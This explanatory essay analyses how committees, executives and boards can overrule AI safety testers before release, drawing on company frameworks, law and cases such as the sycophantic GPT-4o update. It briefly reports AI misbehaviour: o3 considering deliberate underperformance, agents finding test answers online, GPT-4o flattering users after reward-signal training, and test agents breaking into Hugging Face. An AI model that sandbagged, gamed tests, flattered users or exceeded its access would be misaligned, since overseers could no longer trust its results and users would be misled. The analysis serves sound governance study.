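# When less-informed reviewers overrule specialists in AI release decisions

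## What does it mean for a later reviewer to overrule an expert?

Before an AI company releases a new model, it tests the model for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The testers usually don't decide what happens next. Their report goes to a committee, then to an executive, and sometimes to the board of directors. Each of these reviewers can accept the testers' conclusion or go against it, and has usually seen much less of the evidence than the testers did.

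A *specialist* here is a person or team that has examined the model or its safeguards directly. Specialists include evaluators, domain experts such as virologists, and red-teamers, who attack the safeguards to test them. A *later reviewer* is anyone who makes a decision after the specialists, relying mostly on their reports. The *approval chain* is the series of reviews a model goes through before release.

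OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's decision chain. Test results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Other companies organize these decisions differently, but this chain is a reasonable template for an invented example.

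### What reaches each stage

Suppose a company wants to know whether Kestrel, a model it has trained, could help a beginner make a known biological threat. The company has set a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, chosen in advance, that triggers required safeguards. Before testing, it decided that a pass rate of 60% on a set of laboratory-planning tasks would suggest that Kestrel had reached the threshold. Its testers give Kestrel 400 of these tasks, and it passes 232, or 58%.

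The testers have the transcripts, which record what the model wrote, which tools it used and what those tools returned. Among the failures, they notice 40 tasks that Kestrel abandoned partway with no error or explanation. They think it could have finished about half of these, which would bring it to 252 passes, or 63%, and put it above the threshold.

Real evaluations produce puzzles like this. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of transcripts and compared their findings with reports from several testing organizations. They list ways a score can be too low. For example, a grader may count a task as failed when the model refused or abandoned it, and a scoring bug led one evaluator to underestimate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Scores can also be too high, as when agents in a hacking test found the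 answers in online blogs.

The more worrying examples are those where the score is accurate but leaves out important information. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the project. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model considered underperforming on purpose and then answered honestly. It would have received the same score if it had never considered underperforming.

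Testers don't see everything either. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) calls reading every transcript impractical for large datasets and recommends sampling, for instance from runs that hit tool errors or succeeded suspiciously fast. Language models now do some of the reading. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used one such tool and checked a sample of what it flagged by hand. This showed that a ready-made agent in a popular benchmark's official code contained actual test questions among its worked examples, but only after the evaluation of that agent was finished.

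Kestrel's safety committee gets a report, which in OpenAI's version contains the automated test results and "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results". The 40 abandoned tasks appear only if a tester thought them noteworthy. If they do appear, it might be in a paragraph that ends with the testers' advice to treat the threshold as reached. The committee can weigh that advice and ask for more tests, but without the transcripts it cannot easily tell whether "about half" is a careful estimate or a hunch. It also has material that the testers may lack, such as a second report on the safeguards and on residual risk, the risk that remains once they are in place.

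The chief executive gets the committee's recommendation and a one-page summary. The summary reduces the paragraph to one sentence: Kestrel scored just below the threshold, and the test may understate its ability. It omits the 63% figure and the advice.

The board gets a briefing on several products and hears that Kestrel completed its evaluations and stayed under the threshold. Some boards also have approval duties. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must approve the company's risk report in special cases, and Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly. But a director who hears only this about Kestrel has no reason to ask about abandoned tasks.

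Nobody in this story lied or broke a rule, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), which reported in 2003 on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, found much the same process at NASA. Foam had struck the shuttle at launch, and engineers used a slide to brief their colleagues on the possible damage. In its title they wrote that the test data indicated "conservatism", and at the very bottom they noted that the debris might be 640 times larger than anything in those data. The investigators concluded that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realizing that it was about a threat to the crew's lives. They wrote that information generally gets "rolled-up", abbreviated and simplified as it rises through a hierarchy, and that weak signals can drop out altogether.

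Some experimental evidence supports this too. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) had 204 people pass on statements about risk along chains of four, with each person seeing only the previous person's version. Probabilities expressed in words ("it is likely") were distorted the most, and the distortion grew with each retelling. When the format included a number, the distortion stayed constant along the chain. People also passed on low probabilities less accurately than high ones, and the low ones drifted toward the middle.

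Neither source is about an AI company. CAIB was explaining a disaster, so it was looking for failures. The "low" probability in the experiment was 25%, far higher than the probabilities that matter in most arguments about catastrophic risk. The finding about words still seems likely to apply to AI companies, because people interpret the same word differently even before anyone retells it. Full Fact's *How to communicate uncertainty* notes that some readers take "likely" to mean a 60% chance and others 30%. Specialists can provide part of the remedy, since they owe decision makers a candid account of what they do and do not know, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* puts it. An estimate such as "we think 63%" is more useful to a chief executive than the word "possible".

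### Blocking and releasing

A later reviewer can go against specialists in two ways. In a *blocking veto*, the testers clear Kestrel but the chief executive stops the release. In a *release over objection*, the testers advise against release or express doubts, but the chief executive releases Kestrel anyway.

A blocking veto and a release over objection can each be right or wrong. A veto may catch a danger that the specialists missed, or it may be a *wrongful block*, which holds back a system whose risks were acceptable. A release over objection may rightly set aside an exaggerated worry, or it may be a *wrongful release*, which puts out a system whose risks were unacceptable. Both errors can also occur without any overruling. For example, specialists can clear a dangerous model and every later reviewer can agree.

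Whether later reviewers should defer to an expert depends partly on whether they would be blocking a model or releasing one, because the two mistakes have different consequences. A company that wrongly blocks a model can release it next month, but it may not be able to undo a wrongful release. OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for harms that are immediate or beyond remedy, and it defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Delay also harms people, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to those who repair them, and some flaws stay open each month it is withheld.

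Specialists' objections and clearances also rest on different kinds of evidence. An objection usually rests on something the testers found, whereas a clearance rests on their having looked for problems and found none. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. So a chief executive who releases a model over an objection should have an answer to the specific finding, while one who blocks a cleared model may need only a good reason to think the search fell short. But every search could have gone on longer, and a reviewer who accepted that as a sufficient reason would never release anything.

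Blocking a model that specialists cleared and releasing one over their objections also differ in what people learn afterwards. After a release, people may see whether the model causes harm, but if the company blocks it, nobody finds out what would have happened. A reviewer who often blocks models wrongly may therefore never discover it. Even if we showed that executives who block cleared models are usually right, we would still know very little about executives who release models over objections.

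### Three ways to be less informed

People often say that executives know less than specialists, as if this were a single fact. Three separate things tend to hide under it.

A later reviewer may have less evidence than the expert, less skill in reading it, or different aims. Kestrel's chief executive hasn't seen the 400 transcripts but could, in principle, ask for them. Even with all of them, a chief executive with no training in biology couldn't tell a workable laboratory protocol from a plausible bad one. Or the chief executive may understand the test perfectly well and want to launch before a competitor does, in which case more evidence or training won't resolve the disagreement.

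The Columbia investigation has examples of all three. Managers refused the engineers' request for pictures of the possible damage, so everyone was short of evidence. The damage-prediction software had recently passed from an experienced team in California to engineers in Houston, who used it on a flight for the first time without consulting the old team. The Houston engineers had the data but lacked the experience. As for aims, CAIB described program managers as governed by cost, schedule and getting the mission done. It also found that safety staff had to argue their case in meetings where the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability", so the better-informed side is not always the more cautious one.

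A chief executive may also know more than the specialists about other things that bear on the decision. A virologist who grades Kestrel's answers may not know how well the company's monitoring catches misuse, what its legal exposure is, or that the first customers will be fifty laboratories the company has vetted. Government regulators are used to this. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) treats estimates of health risk as one input among several in the US Environmental Protection Agency's decisions. OpenAI likewise describes outside experts' opinions as one part of the evidence before the SAG, and notes that these experts may not know much about AI.

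It matters what the later reviewer disputes. A chief executive might accept the specialists' finding that the biology is dangerous but point out that only vetted laboratories will have access, which the specialists may not have known. A chief executive who rejects the finding itself should be able to explain what the specialists got wrong.

### What counts as overruling

A decision counts as overruling only if specialists had reached a view, the later reviewer knew of it, and the decision went against it. Many episodes that look like overruling fail one of these conditions.

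The Kestrel case does not meet the second condition. The testers believed that the model had reached the threshold, and the chief executive released it as though it had not, but the summary page left out the advice that was in the committee's report. This was a failure of communication, and fixing it means changing what is reported to the decision-maker. If the chief executive had read the testers' paragraph and still released Kestrel without the required safeguards, it would have been a release over objection.

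A rushed decision usually doesn't meet the first condition. If the company gives its testers four days for work that needs four weeks, or nobody runs a test, the testers may have no view to overrule by the time of the decision. When NASA's managers refused the request for pictures, they went against the engineers on whether to take pictures. They did not overrule a finding that the shuttle was unsafe, because the engineers couldn't reach one without the pictures. CAIB complained that the refusal left the engineers having to prove that there was a danger, when the managers should have demanded proof of safety. This is a separate failure from overruling, and arguably a worse one.

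Cases where the specialists disagree are harder to classify. If three testers think Kestrel is over the line and three do not, any decision goes against three of them, and a chief executive who picks a side is settling a dispute rather than overruling the specialists. If they split five to one, it seems fair to say the specialists had a view. There is no sharp boundary between these cases.

It also matters whose view the reviewer rejects. If the committee rejects the testers' advice and the chief executive then reinstates it, the chief executive has overruled the committee and sided with the specialists.

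The outcome is deliberately not among the conditions, because people find it very hard to judge a decision apart from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, with five studies of medical choices and gambles, and Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first study with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. He or his physician chose an operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of the patients who have it. Participants who read that the operation had failed rated the decision roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations lower than those who read that it had succeeded. The gap was about 0.6 even among people who said that outcomes should not count, though that estimate is less precise.

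Suppose the specialists put the chance of serious harm from releasing Kestrel at 5%, the chief executive puts it at 0.5%, and the company releases it. If no harm follows, an outsider who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should favor the chief executive's by only about 51 to 49. If harm does follow, the outsider should favor the specialists' estimate by ten to one. That is real evidence about whose estimate was better, but it doesn't settle whether the release was a bad decision. That depends on what the company stood to gain from the release and what the chief executive knew at the time.

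## Who can overrule whom before an AI model is released?

At the leading AI companies, the people who test a model usually advise and an executive decides. The companies set this out in published safety frameworks, which differ mostly in the checks they place on that executive's decision. Some give a board or an outside trust a say, and some commit the company to writing down its reasons. Hardly any give specialists a way to contest the decision. OpenAI's framework is the most explicit about who outranks whom.

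### From test results to a recommendation at OpenAI

OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework to each frontier model it plans to release, to agents that substantially advance the state of the art (even if only its own staff will use them), and to older models when it changes how people can use them, for example by letting customers retrain them. If it's unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final decision. This is one of the few decisions the SAG makes by itself, and it matters because a model outside the framework never gets a report that anyone could overrule. The SAG also approves the threat models (accounts of how an ability could lead to mass harm) that shape what the testers look for.

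A covered model first goes through automated tests. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has an "indicative threshold", like the 60% line for the invented model Kestrel. The results go to the SAG in the Capabilities Report.

The scores don't bind the SAG. For Kestrel, which scored 58%, the SAG could conclude that the model is under the threshold and recommend no further action. It could ask for a "deep dive", which might mean expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. Or it could decide that Kestrel has reached the threshold anyway, because OpenAI bases the determination on "holistic judgment", which includes how far the tests can be trusted. A committee that hears about the 40 abandoned tasks can use that discretion either to take the testers' worry seriously or to explain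 it away.

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for each kind of danger. A model at the High level makes an existing way of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new way of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

If a model reaches a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. The report should also note any significant gaps in the information. The SAG reads it alongside the Capabilities Report and considers what other companies have released, since a dangerous model adds less risk if a similar one is already available.

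The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI does not list simply advising against release as an option, so in practice the SAG can at most advise against releasing the model yet.

### What the chief executive can do with it

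The chief executive or their delegate, whom OpenAI calls "Leadership", can reject the SAG's recommendation and accept any residual risk. They can also decide without the SAG's participation, and OpenAI states in Appendix B of the framework that the SAG cannot "filibuster". The committee therefore can't stop a release by voting against it or by delaying.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair, who has the final say within the SAG. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI says this is meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives, which is sensible, but it also means leadership can remove a member who objects too often by not reappointing them. Leadership controls the resources for further work on safeguards as well.

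There is a decent argument for concentrating power like this. Somebody has to answer for the decision, and a committee that could block a release by failing to finish its work would have power without much responsibility. The argument is weaker for letting the chief executive choose the advisers, because the chief executive could keep the last word even if someone else chose them.

It's unclear whether a chief executive who rejects the SAG's advice would breach the framework. OpenAI commits not to release a High-level model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the SAG is responsible for assessing whether they do. Suppose the SAG finds that they don't, and the chief executive releases the model anyway. An employee who objected would call this a breach, but the chief executive could answer that they had judged the safeguards sufficient and so kept the commitment. The chief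 executive's reading is probably correct, because the power to accept residual risk would mean little if the SAG's finding were binding. If so, the chief executive can release any High-level model whose safeguards they judge sufficient, unless the board steps in.

OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. The SAG could then clear a model that it would have rejected under the old requirements, without anyone being overruled. OpenAI doesn't promise a similar announcement for an ordinary rejection of the SAG's advice.

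### The board and the staff

OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course of action. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025, their terms included the committee's formal power to veto a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

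These powers depend on directors hearing about a problem in time. The framework doesn't require the chief executive to wait for the committee before releasing a model. The SAG dates to the framework's first version, from December 2023, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarizes. In that version, OpenAI said the board would receive the documents it needed without having to ask. The 2025 wording puts more of the burden on directors to ask. A late reversal may also achieve little, because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

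OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the SAG, along with the SAG's decision and its reasoning. It doesn't promise to keep an internal record of the chief executive's reasoning, although for major releases it says it will publish its reasons for deploying the model, with redactions where necessary. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation. This could matter because an employee who has read the summary can tell, if the model is released, whether the company followed the SAG's advice.

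That employee's next step is less clear. Anyone at OpenAI can report a possible violation of the framework or raise a concern about how the company is applying it, and OpenAI promises to investigate suspected noncompliance. But a tester who complains that the chief executive weighed the evidence badly isn't alleging a violation, because the framework lets the chief executive weigh it. OpenAI describes no way for the tester to take that disagreement to the board.

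### A framework under revision

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework. Agents running one of its cybersecurity tests had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Early evidence also suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said only that the company would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and release, and did not mention any change to who decides.

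OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its April 2025 framework as of early December 2026, so that procedure still seems to be in force. The company used the framework to assess Astra in September.

The missing revision matters most at the Critical level. In 2025 OpenAI had no standard for the safeguards a Critical model would need. It committed to halting development of any such model until it had specified that standard, and said it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI described those safeguards at length and may well have set a Critical standard internally. But without a published standard, outsiders can't check its conclusion against a rule written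 beforehand.

Some of the changes OpenAI made that summer give specialists the power to stop work inside the company. Automated monitors now watch Astra whenever it uses tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes "blocking" alignment tests that come before wider use of Astra by staff. Under these rules, doubt is enough to stop internal work, whereas the SAG's doubts cannot stop an external release unless the chief executive shares them. When OpenAI announced the new rules, it did not explain who can waive a failed test or order paused work to resume.

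That summer, it also became less clear who OpenAI's specialists are. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### The justification OpenAI has to write

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The document doesn't change who approves a release, and it refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for those details.

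It does require OpenAI, when releasing a covered model, to document why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. For Kestrel, the justification might be that only fifty vetted laboratories will have access, and it would no longer hold if the company opened the model to everyone. If a later reviewer writes that down, the specialists can check it. The duty also covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the older Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

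OpenAI says the recommendations of the SAG and outside experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". The company has to explain why it accepted the risk, but it doesn't have to record that the SAG disagreed or answer the SAG's argument. A chief executive could release Kestrel over the SAG's objection without mentioning that objection in the justification.

Under the document, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees these risks for EU purposes. Both that board and the Safety and Security Committee see material changes to the document. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the Irish directors can stop a release.

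### Anthropic's second signature

Anthropic's rules have required two people to agree to a release. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release it. If they chose to release it, they first had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the underlying report and any feedback on it. The directors and trustees could therefore object before the release, but they had no vote on it.

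The second signatory can also be a scientist. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of the company, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Someone with that background can question a tester's method in ways most directors can't, even if he relies on the testers' reports to know what happened in a particular test.

Anthropic replaced much of this policy in February 2026. According to GovAI, the original policy tied levels of ability to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Under a rule like that, an executive who wants to release a model over an objection has to argue that the model is below the level that requires the safeguards. The new policy dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. It relies more on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are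 acceptable. Anthropic said it would publish these reports every three to six months. An argument about overall risk leaves more to judgment than a threshold does, which makes it more important that the board and the Trust have to approve some of these reports.

The Trust gained two other powers on April 29, 2026, according to Anthropic. It can request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of external reviewers. Neither power lets the trustees block a model by themselves. But trustees who doubt the internal specialists' conclusions can now have other specialists check them, which is probably more useful than a veto based on a hunch.

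Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It has separate rules on how to select external reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews should cover. More unusually, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the assessment of whether Claude models might cause catastrophic harm.

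A Risk Report can cover several models and needn't follow the launch schedule, so approving a report is not the same as approving a release. Staff who think the company is breaking its policy can use a noncompliance procedure, which comes with a rule against retaliation. Like OpenAI's, this procedure deals with broken rules, so a specialist who only thinks a decision was wrong may not be able to use it.

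### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The frameworks these four companies published in 2025 give less detail about who can overrule whom. Companies often revise such documents, so some provisions may have changed since.

Google DeepMind comes closest to giving a committee the power to block a release. Under its September 2025 framework, once a model reaches a capability threshold, the company releases it only after a corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At OpenAI, by contrast, a release can go ahead even if the SAG is not persuaded. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named the AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, as one of the bodies that might review a dangerous model. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether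 its chief executive, or Google's, can overrule such a body.

Microsoft's February 2025 framework gives the release decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance program, or to their delegates. They receive the test documentation and a recommendation, which must include an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers must also judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. This question suits a less-informed reviewer, because an executive who can't interpret a biology transcript can still ask how long the testers had and what they would have tried with another month.

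Under the framework Meta published in the same month, research and product teams review a model's residual risk, and reviewers from other disciplines join as needed. A leadership team then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the model. Meta doesn't identify the members of the leadership team.

In August 2025 xAI instead published numerical criteria for release. One was that its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted requests. The company planned to assign "risk owners" to areas such as weapons and cyberattacks, but did not say who makes the release decision. A numerical threshold leaves less for an executive to overrule, but someone still has to choose the threshold and the test, and the score can leave out problems, as it did with Kestrel's abandoned tasks.

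| Company (date of rules) | Who recommends? | Who decides? | Who can reverse it? | Must the company record its reasons? | Can specialists appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | Yes: the SAG's reasoning, and a justification for accepting the risk | No; staff can report violations and concerns |
| Anthropic (May 2025, with 2026 changes) | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) | Not specified; board and Trust must approve some Risk Reports | Yes, in Risk Reports | No; staff can report noncompliance |
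| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Teams that prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Not specified | A safety case, but not the reasons for accepting it | Not specified |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff who prepare the deployment recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Not specified | A written recommendation | No; staff can report concerns, anonymously if they wish |
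| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI (August 2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No; whistleblower protections only |

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The framework must also describe the internal governance that ensures these reviews happen. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

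The law doesn't specify who should decide or how much weight specialists' advice should carry. If a company's framework allows the chief executive to reject that advice, doing so complies with the law. But a chief executive who fails to hear from a committee when the company's published procedure requires it may have broken the law as well as company policy.

California also comes closer than the companies do to giving specialists an appeal. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risk report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The company must update the employee every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. So a tester whose warning the chief executive has dismissed can get it to the board without the chief executive's permission. But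 the report could take up to three months to reach the directors, and the model may well be out by then. An ordinary disagreement about a borderline score might not qualify for this process.

The European Union asks for more through its AI Act, which puts duties on the developers of the most capable models. Its Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that accept the safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. They must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this conclusion and describes how they decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. This description reveals more than a justification alone, because a company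 whose own safety committee had objected would find it hard to give an honest account of its decision without mentioning the objection.

The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, advising on and monitoring it, and checking that these arrangements work. The executive who supports and monitors the risk work can't also run the business activities that create the risk. Signatories should also let staff challenge decisions about risk and protect the independence of those who assess it. These provisions don't give specialists a veto, so a signatory's leaders can still proceed after hearing a challenge.

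### What the documents leave unsaid

None of these frameworks commits a company to publishing how often its leaders reject advice. That number would be useful but hard to interpret. If a chief executive accepted all 40 of a safety committee's recommendations, the chief executive may defer to the committee, or the committee may have learned to recommend only what the chief executive will accept. To tell which, an outsider would need the committee's early drafts, or at least a record of what its members thought before they knew what leadership wanted.

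Disagreement inside the committee may also never reach the chief executive, because OpenAI lets the SAG's chair make the group's final decisions and doesn't promise to pass on minority views. OpenAI also doesn't limit whom the chief executive can designate to decide, so that person could be the head of the product that is waiting for the model. These details can stay hidden even after a real review. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient, without identifying who had recommended or approved the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, doesn't identify them either.

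The frameworks have the fewest rules for vetoes that block a release. Companies wrote them to decide when a dangerous model may be released, so nearly all the duties to document and justify apply to decisions to release. A chief executive who holds back a model that every specialist has cleared generally doesn't have to explain the decision in writing. The specialists may never learn whether the reason was a flaw in their testing, fear of bad publicity or vague unease, so they can't tell whether to test differently next time.

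## When have AI companies gone against their own specialists?

Evidence about the known cases comes from a few company statements, a few named witnesses and a lot of anonymous reporting. Many of the famous cases don't count as overruling, often because the specialists had no settled view or the person deciding may not have heard it. The best-documented case of overruling involved a fairly routine update to ChatGPT, and most of what is known about it comes from OpenAI itself.

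### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update was one of five major ones in about a year, mostly meant to change the model's personality and make it more helpful. A week later, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explained what had gone wrong.

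OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers against several "reward signals" and adjusting the models to favor answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

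OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch. The offline evaluations, which are tests without live users, generally looked good. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

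In-house experts also talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some said its behavior felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

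OpenAI then had to choose whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

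OpenAI's decision to launch only just counts as overruling its testers. The people deciding knew about the testers' doubts and discussed them, then launched anyway. But OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision, or that any tester advised against launching. Whoever decided also wasn't simply less informed, since they had the user data as well as the testers' comments.

In November 2025 The New York Times reported, citing employees, that the team testing the model had found it too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, the testers' warning was clearer than OpenAI's account suggests, and the decision to launch looks worse.

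### Why the user data won

Even by OpenAI's account, the testers' unease was better evidence about whether the model was sycophantic than the A/B test was. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like sycophantic models. OpenAI had also just trained the model partly on those same ratings, so the test largely repeated a measurement already used in training. It couldn't show whether the model had learned to please people in a way that was bad for them.

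Good results on the offline evaluations should not have made a reviewer much less worried about sycophancy, because a model can get a perfect score on a math test and still tell a user that quitting their medication is a brave decision.

Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious behavioral fault, and that the testers say "slightly off" about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Hearing this should raise the estimated chance of a fault from 10% to 25%. That seems like plenty of reason to delay a personality update for a week when hundreds of millions of people use the product.

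The chance that an update is bad when testers feel uneasy about it depends heavily on how often they complain about updates that are fine. If they call half of the fine ones "slightly off", their unease raises the chance only to about 12%. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers felt this way about earlier updates. Without that figure, it's hard to tell how bad the decision was at the time, rather than in hindsight.

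I suspect the numbers also carried more weight because they were easier to act on. If users prefer the new version, the next step is obvious. When testers say only that it feels off, the person deciding doesn't know what the harm is, how large it might be, or what would settle the question. That person can still ask the testers for the five conversations that bothered them most. Doing so would have taken an afternoon, and sycophancy isn't hard to spot in a transcript once somebody points to it.

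In response, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. Other changes included giving more weight to hands-on testing, building tests for sycophancy, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model early. OpenAI didn't say how strong a tester's unease has to be to block a launch, so someone will still have to judge that each time.

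### Bard, Bing and the first GPT-4o

People often cite three older episodes as examples of companies ignoring their safety staff. They are weaker evidence of overruling than the 2025 update, though they may be more worrying in other ways.

In March 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public, about four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The New York Times reported the following month that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the reviewers' director, Jen Gennai, altered their risk review to remove the recommendation against launching and play down the dangers.

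Gennai disputed this, telling the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to advise on whether to go ahead. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who decided on a limited launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

These accounts conflict about the risks, but together they suggest that the reviewers advised against launching and that their advice never got past their director. If so, Gennai overruled them, but the senior leaders may not have, because they may never have learned of the recommendation. This resembles the Kestrel example, except that here someone allegedly removed the advice on purpose.

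In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo said the two companies' joint safety board, which was meant to approve such tests, hadn't approved this one. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that they had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

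Microsoft's reversal makes this one of the better-established cases, but nobody has described a specialist finding that Microsoft rejected, so it isn't an example of overruling. The company skipped a stage of the approval chain, which left the board no chance to form a view. Kokotajlo also said that once the board found out, from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, it did nothing to stop a wider rollout. If so, the board failed to use its power to object, which is a different problem from an executive ignoring its objections.

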